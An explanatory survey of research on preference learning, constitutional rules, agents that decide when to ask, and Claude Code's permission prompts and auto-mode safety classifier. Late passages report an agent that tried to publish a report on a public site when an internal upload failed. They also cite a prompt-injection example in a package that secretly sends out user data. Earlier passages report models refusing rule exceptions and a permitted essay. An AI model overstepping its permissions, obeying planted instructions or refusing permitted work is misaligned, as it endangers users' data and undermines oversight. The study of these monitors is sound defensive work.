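Recent systems accept reasons written as sentences, so engineers don't need to prepare a list of features. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot arm that had to pick up the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red, so the preferences were equally consistent with choosing by size or by colour. Each preference came with a reason, such as "the cube is larger".

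A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the system represents behaviour. The system splits its representation of each behaviour into a part along that direction and a part perpendicular to it, then learns to explain the preference using only the part along the direction. This discourages the system from using colour, even though no example showed a small red cube beside a large blue one.

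The researchers then swapped the colours. A reward model trained on preferences alone picked the better behaviour 54% of the time. Training it together with a second task, in which the larger cube was blue, raised this to 60%, and adding reasons raised it to 82%. With reasons for only a quarter of the preferences, accuracy was still 78%. Doubling the number of preferences to 2,000 per task raised accuracy with reasons to 91% but barely helped the methods that didn't use reasons. A program supplied all the preferences and reasons, and people's reasons would probably be less consistent.

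A person may also give only part of the reason. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) used a robot that carries coffee past a table, a laptop and a person. The robot receives demonstrations along with instructions that omit the object to avoid, such as "Stay away". A language model compares the demonstration with the shortest route to work out which object the person probably meant. In tests, its suggestions included the intended instruction 76% of the time, so the demonstration often made a follow-up question unnecessary.

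The language model then marks which of the 19 numbers describing a scene are irrelevant. A system can delete those numbers, or it can keep them and be penalized in training whenever they change its reward. The penalty worked better. Deletion worked when the marks were correct but did badly with the language model's own marks, because the system could not recover a relevant number once it was deleted. With a penalty, the data can correct a mistake by the person or the language model, but only if they contain a relevant example. A third method, which only gave the instruction to the reward model as an extra input, needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well as the penalty.

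### Constitutions and specifications

Developers of language models also write rules in advance, in a document called a *constitution* or *model specification* that describes how a model should behave. These rules answer questions that the model would otherwise have to ask.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe how Anthropic's original method, Constitutional AI, turns such a document into training data:

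1. A model writes answers to potentially harmful requests.
2. A copy of the model criticizes each answer in light of one randomly chosen rule, and the model revises the answer. These steps repeat several times.
3. Developers train a new model on the revised answers.
4. The new model writes pairs of answers, and a judge model decides which one better follows a randomly chosen rule.
5. Reinforcement learning uses these judgments to train the model further.

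People write each rule once, and a model judge applies it many times. If the judge makes 100,000 comparisons using one of 56 rules each time, it applies each rule about 1,800 times on average. But the training depends on how the judge reads the rule. Under "minimize harm", one judge may count only physical injury, while another also counts damage to reputation. The rule's text is consistent with both readings, and each is a separate hypothesis about what the writers wanted.

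### Finding unclear rules by comparing judges

If each reading of a rule is treated as a hypothesis, the cases on which readings disagree show where the rule is unclear. In a study by He and colleagues, five language models judged whether answers from real conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's 2023 constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of them.

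Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such cases. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph with no caveats, promising the board that moving to the cloud will save 50%. Twelve models answered each request, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each of the two values. On more than 70,000 requests, the answers differed substantially across most of the models.

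They then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification. All five failed on 0.7% of the requests where they disagreed least and 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. When very different answers all fail, the specification may leave no acceptable answer. Zhang and colleagues found real conflicts of this kind, for example between assuming that users have good intentions and withholding risky information. But at least one model passed on about 90% of the most contested requests, so someone has to read the requests that disagreement flags to see whether the specification is at fault.

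The three judges often disagreed about compliance. Any two of them gave the same verdict 68% to 77% of the time. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge passed the answer because it contained nothing false, and another failed it for leaving out well-established science.

This test can't find errors that all the models share. Every OpenAI model refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification tells models to present any point of view on request. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) recommends using models from different companies because related models share biases, so their agreement doesn't show that a rule is clear. It uses disagreement among the models to find gaps in the rules, not to decide by majority vote what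 the rules mean.

A list of clear rules may still not specify how to combine them. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) keeps the rules fixed and compares ways of reaching a decision, including a majority vote among the rules, a vote that gives some rules priority, and a language model that reads the whole list. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Clifford and colleagues found that different ways of applying the same constitution agreed only 73% of the time.

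Dong, Thorburn and colleagues also propose a score for how ambiguous a rule is. Raters say whether the rule permits a case and whether it prohibits the case. If *x* is the average support for permitting the case, the case's score is 4*x*(1 − *x*), and the rule's score is the average over all cases. If seven out of ten raters are sure that a rule permits a case and three are sure that it doesn't, the case's score is 0.84. The method correctly ranked rules that sound decisive but divide people when applied, whereas a language model asked to rate ambiguity directly failed to do so.

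Some ambiguity is useful because it lets a law adapt to technology that lawmakers didn't foresee. A vague rule is also less dangerous if the system asks a person when the readings differ instead of silently picking one.

### Rewriting rules

Once developers have found an unclear rule, they can reword it. In a study by He and colleagues, a language model revised five rules, and a judge model applied each version in twelve ways based on principles that courts use to interpret laws. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy over 5,000 conversations.

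| Original rule | Revised rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery (shortened) | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |

Most of the seven people who checked these revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. But the original rule about torture requires an answer to oppose torture, while an answer that never mentions it satisfies the revised rule. This may explain much of the drop in entropy, since most ordinary conversations have nothing to do with torture and so clearly comply with the new wording. He and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among judges doesn't guarantee that the rule matches its authors' intent. A system that rewrites a rule should therefore show the rule's authors some cases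 where the old and new versions give different results.

A model can also interpret a rule differently when it is given other rules alongside it. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six judge models a simplified version of OpenAI's specification with 57 rules. In one conversation, an assistant told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found no violation when given all 57 rules.

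Across the six judges, 65% to 79% of the rules got significantly different verdicts in the two settings, and nearly all the changes were towards leniency. Many of the largest changes were in rules about style, but judges also became more lenient about some of the most important rules, including one about staying within an agreed scope of autonomy.

The judges' verdict on the whole set conflicted with their separate verdicts in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57. Some of this increase would occur even if judges weren't too lenient when given the full set, because Liao and colleagues count the set as violated if any single rule is. If a judge wrongly finds a violation in 1% of separate checks, and these errors are independent, 57 checks will produce at least one false violation in 44% of conversations. We can't tell from the experiment which verdicts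 were right, because the specification has no answer key.

Rewriting also reduced conflicts between the verdicts here. The two best revisions added explicit priorities and exemptions, so the judge had less need to choose its own order of importance. They removed a conflict in 18% and 21% of all the conversations tested and introduced a new one in 4%.

### Exceptions and repeated errors

Even a clear rule can give the wrong answer in a case its writers didn't consider. A delivery robot told never to cross the garden should still cross it if someone has collapsed there and needs the medicine the robot is carrying. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) found that language models without further training overwhelmingly refused to make exceptions to rules. GPT-4o's refusal rate differed from people's by an average of 42.6 percentage points. Training on people's yes-or-no decisions reduced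 the gap to 29.3 points, and training on their explanations reduced it to 15.9. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, though, yes-or-no decisions worked slightly better than explanations, so the advantage of explanations may depend on the model.

A wrong rule also does more damage than a wrong label. If people mislabel 5% of cases, independently of one another, and the system follows the majority of nine labels for the same kind of case, it will be wrong only about three times in 100,000. A mistaken rule applied nine times produces the same mistake each time. Asking the rule's author to confirm it may not help either, because the author is likely to overlook the same exception again. A question about a specific case can reveal the exception if the system picks a case that the exception covers.

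### Choosing between a rule and a case

The value of information applies to both kinds of question. An answer about a rule gains value from every future decision it settles, but each exception reduces that value. Suppose the delivery robot must decide whether to cross each of 1,000 gardens. Answering a question about one garden takes attention worth 0.1, and writing a rule takes attention worth 2. The rule permits crossing every garden, but crossing is a mistake in 1% of them, and each mistake loses 55.

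Suppose different readings of the rule disagree about 50 of the gardens, and nine of the ten exceptions are among those 50. If people always answer correctly when asked about a specific garden, the expected losses are as follows.

| What the robot does | Attention | Mistakes | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about every garden | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Always follows the rule | 2 | 550 | 552 |
| Follows the rule, but asks when readings disagree | 7 | 55 | 62 |

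Following the rule without ever asking is better than asking about every garden only if exceptions are rarer than about one in 560. To be 95% confident of that from a random sample, the robot would have to check about 1,700 gardens, more than it will ever visit, and find no exceptions. If a mistake lost only 5.5, the rule would be worth following with up to one exception in every 56 gardens.

Asking about a case is therefore better when the decision is rare, when a mistake would be serious, or when people can recognize the right answer but can't explain it. Asking about a rule is better when many decisions depend on the same feature and people can name that feature. The system can also ask both kinds of question, as Basu and colleagues' car does. It can then propose a rule and test it on a case where the most plausible alternative rules give a different answer.

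The robot should also keep some doubt about the rule after the rule passes such tests, so that it can still ask when it first encounters a garden with a pond.

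## Language-model agents that decide when to ask

The delivery robot can calculate the value of a question because someone has given it a list of hypotheses and a number for every outcome. People who use a language model rarely supply either. Someone who asks "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th Street?" could mean the 1947 film, with Edmund Gwenn, or the 1994 remake, with Richard Attenborough. A language model can roughly estimate the value of asking by writing down both possibilities, predicting how a person with each film in mind would reply to a question, and rating its own answer in each case.

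### Calculating with hypotheses written in words

Suppose the agent gives the 1947 film a plausibility of 70% and the remake 30%. If an answer is worth 1 when it names the right actor and 0 otherwise, naming Gwenn is worth 0.7 on average. Asking which film the person means would let the agent name the right actor in either case, which raises the average to 1, so the question is worth 0.3. The agent could also name both actors without asking. If the person would rate that longer answer at 0.95, the question is worth only 0.05.

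Two methods from 2026 automate this calculation. One comes from Dong and colleagues, and the other from Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. At each turn, the agent follows roughly these steps:

1. It gives a plausibility to each possible intention.
2. It proposes a few questions, typically five.
3. It predicts the answer to each question under each hypothesis.
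4. It works out how each predicted answer would change the plausibilities, and how good its best action would then be.
5. It averages the results and subtracts a penalty for asking. If the best question still beats acting now, it asks. Otherwise it acts.

Dong and colleagues' agent often starts from a fixed list, such as 100 animals, and states a probability for each item. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' agent writes its own hypotheses. When answering ambiguous questions, it writes up to five, rates how well each fits the conversation from 0 to 10, and rescales the ratings to add up to 1. The resulting plausibilities are crude. For example, if one hypothesis fits perfectly and gets a 10, while four that the conversation neither supports nor contradicts get a 5 each, the first ends up with only 33%, however strong the evidence for it.

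An agent that writes its own hypotheses can leave out the person's true intention, and so can an agent with a fixed list. The answers the agent predicts then leave it out too, so the agent may estimate that asking would be of little use. If the agent does ask, the person's reply can mention something new, which the agent can add to its list only if it writes its own hypotheses.

### What happens when stakes and costs change

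Dong and colleagues tested their method with two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one task, the agent had to identify an animal for a reward of 1. In the other, it used records of real doctor-patient conversations to choose among 15 diseases for a reward of 10. The results below are for Gemini.

| Method | Animals right | Questions per animal | Diagnoses right | Questions per diagnosis |
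|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 1% | 0 | 6% | 0 |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 28% | 4.8 | 37% | 6.4 |
| Stop at 90% confidence | 36% | 11.3 | 30% | 9.3 |
| Value of information, penalty of 0.01 per question | 28% | 8.5 | 55% | 7.6 |
| Value of information, penalty of 0.05 per question | 15% | 4.2 | 50% | 7.0 |

When the penalty rose fivefold, the agent halved its questions about animals but asked only 8% fewer about diseases, where mistakes were more serious. The agent with a confidence threshold asked more questions about animals than about diseases.

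In diagnosis, the value-of-information agent did better than the agent with the threshold while asking fewer questions, so it must have asked better questions or made better use of the answers.

A pair of examples shows how the stakes affect when the value-of-information agent stops asking. After eight questions about an animal, this agent was 55% confident that it was an alpaca, and it stopped because it estimated that another question was worth no more than the 0.05 penalty for asking. An agent with a 90% confidence threshold went on to question 17 and gave the same correct answer. In the medical example, the threshold agent stopped after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. The value-of-information agent estimated that another question was worth 0.70, asked several more, and correctly diagnosed constipation.

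With GPT-4.1 and the lower penalty, always asking the maximum number of questions scored slightly higher than the value-of-information agent, 14.40 against 14.14, in a total that counted ten animals for every diagnosis. With the higher penalty, always asking scored 6.00, while the value-of-information agent scored 9.07.

In tests with Gemini over a wider range of penalties, the method beat the best tuned alternative at penalties of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 but lost at 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, below the score of 0 for never asking. An agent that estimates accurately and asks only when a question is worth its penalty should do at least as well on average as one that never asks, so the model must have overestimated what its questions were worth. This error mattered more at high penalties.

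Dong and colleagues also tested two tasks closer to everyday use. In the first, the agent saw five of a person's past flight choices and had to predict the next. With GPT-4.1, the value-of-information agent asked 1.5 questions on average and did as well as an agent that always asked four. In the second, the agent shopped online from requests with details such as size or colour removed. At a penalty of 0.05, an agent that never asked scored 0.54 and the value-of-information agent scored 0.52.

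### Acting first and letting the person correct it

An agent can also learn by acting, because a person who gets a wrong answer may correct the agent. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include this possible correction in the value of acting. Their agent estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the plausibility of its leading hypothesis, then predicts what the person would say and how much better its second attempt would be.

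They tested this on ambiguous factual questions like the one about Santa. A language model played the user, and another graded each final answer from 0 to 1. The agent could send up to a set number of words without penalty. Beyond that limit, the penalty rose with length. The table shows results for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The value-of-information and information-gain agents had the largest word allowance.

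| Method | Questions when the first answer is final | Score | Questions when the user can correct it | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | 5.6 | 0.553 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.562 |
| Information gain | 9.1 | 0.536 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 0.556 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low enough | 3.9 | 0.522 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 0.541 |
| Reason step by step, with no explicit calculation | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.568 |

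Only the value-of-information agent asked substantially fewer questions when the user could correct it. With the smallest word allowance, it asked half as many, but the user corrected it so often that they had to clarify slightly more often overall.

The differences in score are small. The model scored 0.495 when it answered immediately and 0.619 when it had the correct answer in advance, so asking closed a little under half of that gap. Generating 20 candidate responses at each step and voting among them scored 0.564 when the first answer was final, but used more than three times as much text.

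More reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model ask more questions. Above the "low" reasoning setting, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few when left to decide for itself. It seemed to use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer.

Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, did better when it answered immediately than when it used any method that asked questions. When asked about Santa, it listed actors from five versions of the story. The grader didn't penalize long answers, so covering every interpretation was a good strategy. This strategy works less well for actions, because an agent can't both delete a file and keep it.

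### Two questions before cooking breakfast

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated household robot that cooks breakfast for someone with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. They scored the robot by the share of these preferences it satisfied, using simulated people whose preferences did not appear in any training data or examples.

| Agent | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
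|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Reasons step by step | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Trained to ask clarifying questions | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Value of information, with complete sets of preferences as hypotheses | 33.0% | 2.0 |
| Value of information, with each preference judged separately | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| The same, with examples of other people's preferences | 56.0% | 2.0 |
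| Knows all the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

When the agent's hypotheses were complete sets of preferences, it did no better than an agent that reasoned step by step. When it judged each preference separately, it satisfied about 50% more preferences with nearly the same number of questions. If a person can have or lack each of 20 preferences, there are about a million complete sets, and a handful of guesses is unlikely to include the right one. Twenty separate probabilities can represent all of these sets, though they ignore connections between preferences.

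The agent may also have stopped too early. The penalty per question was only 0.0005, so even a gain of a tenth of a percentage point would have justified another question. But it usually stopped after about two questions, with performance well below the 65.5% possible with full knowledge. The agent looked only one question ahead, so it may have missed questions that were useful only together. It also had to ask everything before it started cooking, while the agents it was compared with could ask along the way.

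Simulated users may behave differently from real ones. In the factual task, nine people reviewed some of the conversations and agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was good enough in 72 of 89 cases. But people would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, so the experiments may exaggerate how often real people would correct the agent. Another test used a simulated user who brushed off one question in five with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." The method still did well, although its predictions didn't allow for such replies.

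### Asking or shooting in Battleship

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people in a version of the game Battleship. One player, the captain, must sink ships hidden on an 8 × 8 board. Each turn, the captain either shoots at a square or asks a partner a yes-or-no question, with a limit of 40 shots and 15 questions. The researchers recorded 126 games between 42 people, then had the models play as captain on the same boards.

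Three added calculations help the models choose a question, choose a shot, and decide whether to ask or shoot. A program generates many boards that fit what the captain has seen so far and weights them by the partner's answers, allowing for a 10% error rate. The captain can then pick the question with the highest information gain from a list of candidates, and the square most likely to contain a ship. To decide whether to ask or shoot, it compares the chance that its best shot will hit now with 0.95 times the chance after an answer. The 0.95 discourages delay. If the best shot has a 40% chance now and would have a 45% chance after an answer, the captain asks, because 0.95 × 45% is about 43%, which is higher than 40%.

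Without these calculations, the small model Llama 4 Scout won 8% of its comparisons with people and none with GPT-5. With all three, it won 82% against people and 67% against GPT-5, at about 1% of GPT-5's running cost. The share of its questions whose answers it could already have worked out also fell, from 18.5% to 0.2%.

Grand and colleagues scored each game from 0 to 1 by combining the share of ship squares hit with the share of shots that hit. Choosing more informative questions alone raised the weaker models' scores by less than 0.03, because the models often didn't use the answers to aim better. Using all three calculations raised Llama 4 Scout's score from 0.37 to 0.76.

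People and GPT-5 asked about eight questions per game and saved some for later, while the weaker models used nearly all of the 15 allowed, often at the start. Questions didn't count as shots, so a player lost nothing by asking until the questions ran out. The winner might change if each question used up a shot.

The program could also generate every kind of board that the rules allow. Nobody can write a similar program for everything a person might want, so a real assistant has to rely on the model's own guesses, as in the other two experiments.

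### How often coding agents stop and people interrupt

Some evidence about real users comes from coding agents, which read and edit files and run commands on a person's computer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of the company's agent, Claude Code. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but one in a thousand lasts more than 45 minutes.

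New users interrupt about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent run without approving anything in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asks more than twice as often as people interrupt it, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Only some of its stops are about what the person wants. It stops most often to offer a choice between approaches, which accounts for 35% of stops. Another 13% are to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% are to ask for approval. Many others are to get test results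 or passwords.

Anthropic acknowledges that these figures can't show whether the agent asks at the right moments. In about a third of interruptions, users supply missing technical context or a correction, and the agent probably should have asked in some of those cases. But logs don't record what would have happened if the agent had asked, or how many wrong guesses nobody noticed.

Differences between new and experienced users are also hard to interpret. People who dislike the agent may quit using it, so those with hundreds of sessions may have been more trusting from the start. A language model classified the reasons for stopping, and privacy rules prevented people from checking its classifications directly against the conversations.

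### Approving without reading

Claude Code originally asked for permission before it ran most commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because a careful reader would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. People rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests they pay more attention to plans, but plans may instead be wrong more often than single commands.

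An experiment can separate these explanations. Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. At some point in each session, the firm replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

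The testers may have been less careful than they would be at home because none of their own work was at stake. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, and this may have made them more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% suggests that repeated requests make people less attentive, but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

When people read this inattentively, their approval is only weak evidence that a command is safe. Suppose a command has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and people approve every harmless command and 86.4% of dangerous ones. A "yes" then lowers the chance of danger only from 2% to 1.7%. An agent that treats the "yes" as informed permission makes the same mistake as the garden robot that asked whether to take the quick way.

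People also find ways to avoid permission requests. Anthropic found that by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some commands in advance. Many of these rules allow any Python program to run, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

### Replacing the person with a classifier

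Anthropic's alternative, *auto mode*, has a second model check commands before they run. Anthropic explains that this model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's own explanation, which might be persuasive but wrong. When the model blocks a command, the agent looks for another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

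The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. It stopped 800 that testers had approved, and testers stopped only six that it had let through. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

The classifier did less well on dangerous actions that the agent had attempted in real work at Anthropic, missing 17% of them. There were only 52 such actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected that the action was dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

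The classifier works in two stages. The first stage alone blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of those 52 dangerous ones. A second, slower check of whatever the first stage flags cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 10,000 actions the second check prevents about 810 false alarms and lets through one more dangerous action. The second check is therefore worth using unless a dangerous action does more than about 800 times as much damage as a false alarm.

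Anthropic also reports that, among sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had safer tasks.

Anthropic sells the product it is evaluating. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't keep them safe, but notes that 11% of dangerous commands still got through. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode stops attacks hidden in the material an agent reads. In his example, a software package includes instructions to download some files before running tests. The download command looks like a normal part of the task, but the tool it runs secretly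 sends out the user's data.

### Three rules for the same 10,000 actions

A made-up example shows how permission lists, confidence thresholds and value of information differ. Suppose a coding agent takes 10,000 actions, and each question it asks counts as a loss of 0.5.

| Kind of action | Number | Chance that the user objects | Loss if so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small edits that are easy to undo | 9,000 | 10% | 1 |
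| Python programs that only read data | 800 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Python programs that delete records | 100 | 2% | 1,000 |
| Direct commands that delete records | 100 | 2% | 1,000 |

On average, the user would object to four of the 200 deletions. The permission list in this example allows edits and Python programs, so the agent asks only about direct deletion commands. Under the confidence rule, the agent asks whenever it is less than 95% sure the user would approve. Under the value-of-information rule, asking about an edit is worth at most 0.1 and asking about a deletion up to 20, so the agent asks only about deletions.

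| Rule | Questions | Harmful deletions missed by careful readers | Missed if people catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 10,000 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Permission list | 100 | 2 | 3.7 |
| Ask below 95% confidence | 9,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Value of information | 200 | 0 | 3.5 |

The permission list fails because it is based on the type of command, not what the command does. When auto mode is on, Anthropic addresses this by suspending rules that allow any Python program to run. Under the confidence rule, the agent asks about edits that hardly matter but not about harmful deletions. Raising the confidence threshold to 99% would catch every harmful deletion but would require 9,200 questions.

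The value-of-information rule does best here because the agent has the correct probabilities and losses. If it badly underestimated the chance of an objection, it would delete the records without asking, like the overconfident garden robot. Gemini's results at high penalties show that a model's estimates can also be wrong in the other direction.

The last column shows that asking fewer questions isn't enough if people don't read them. Even if people caught 17% of the four harmful deletions, as testers did early in a session, they would miss an average of 3.3. The agent could instead put its most important decisions into a plan, which people seem to examine more closely. But a plan can't include steps the agent thinks of only later. In one case at Anthropic, an agent tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when that failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing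 site. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the agent asked the user what to do.
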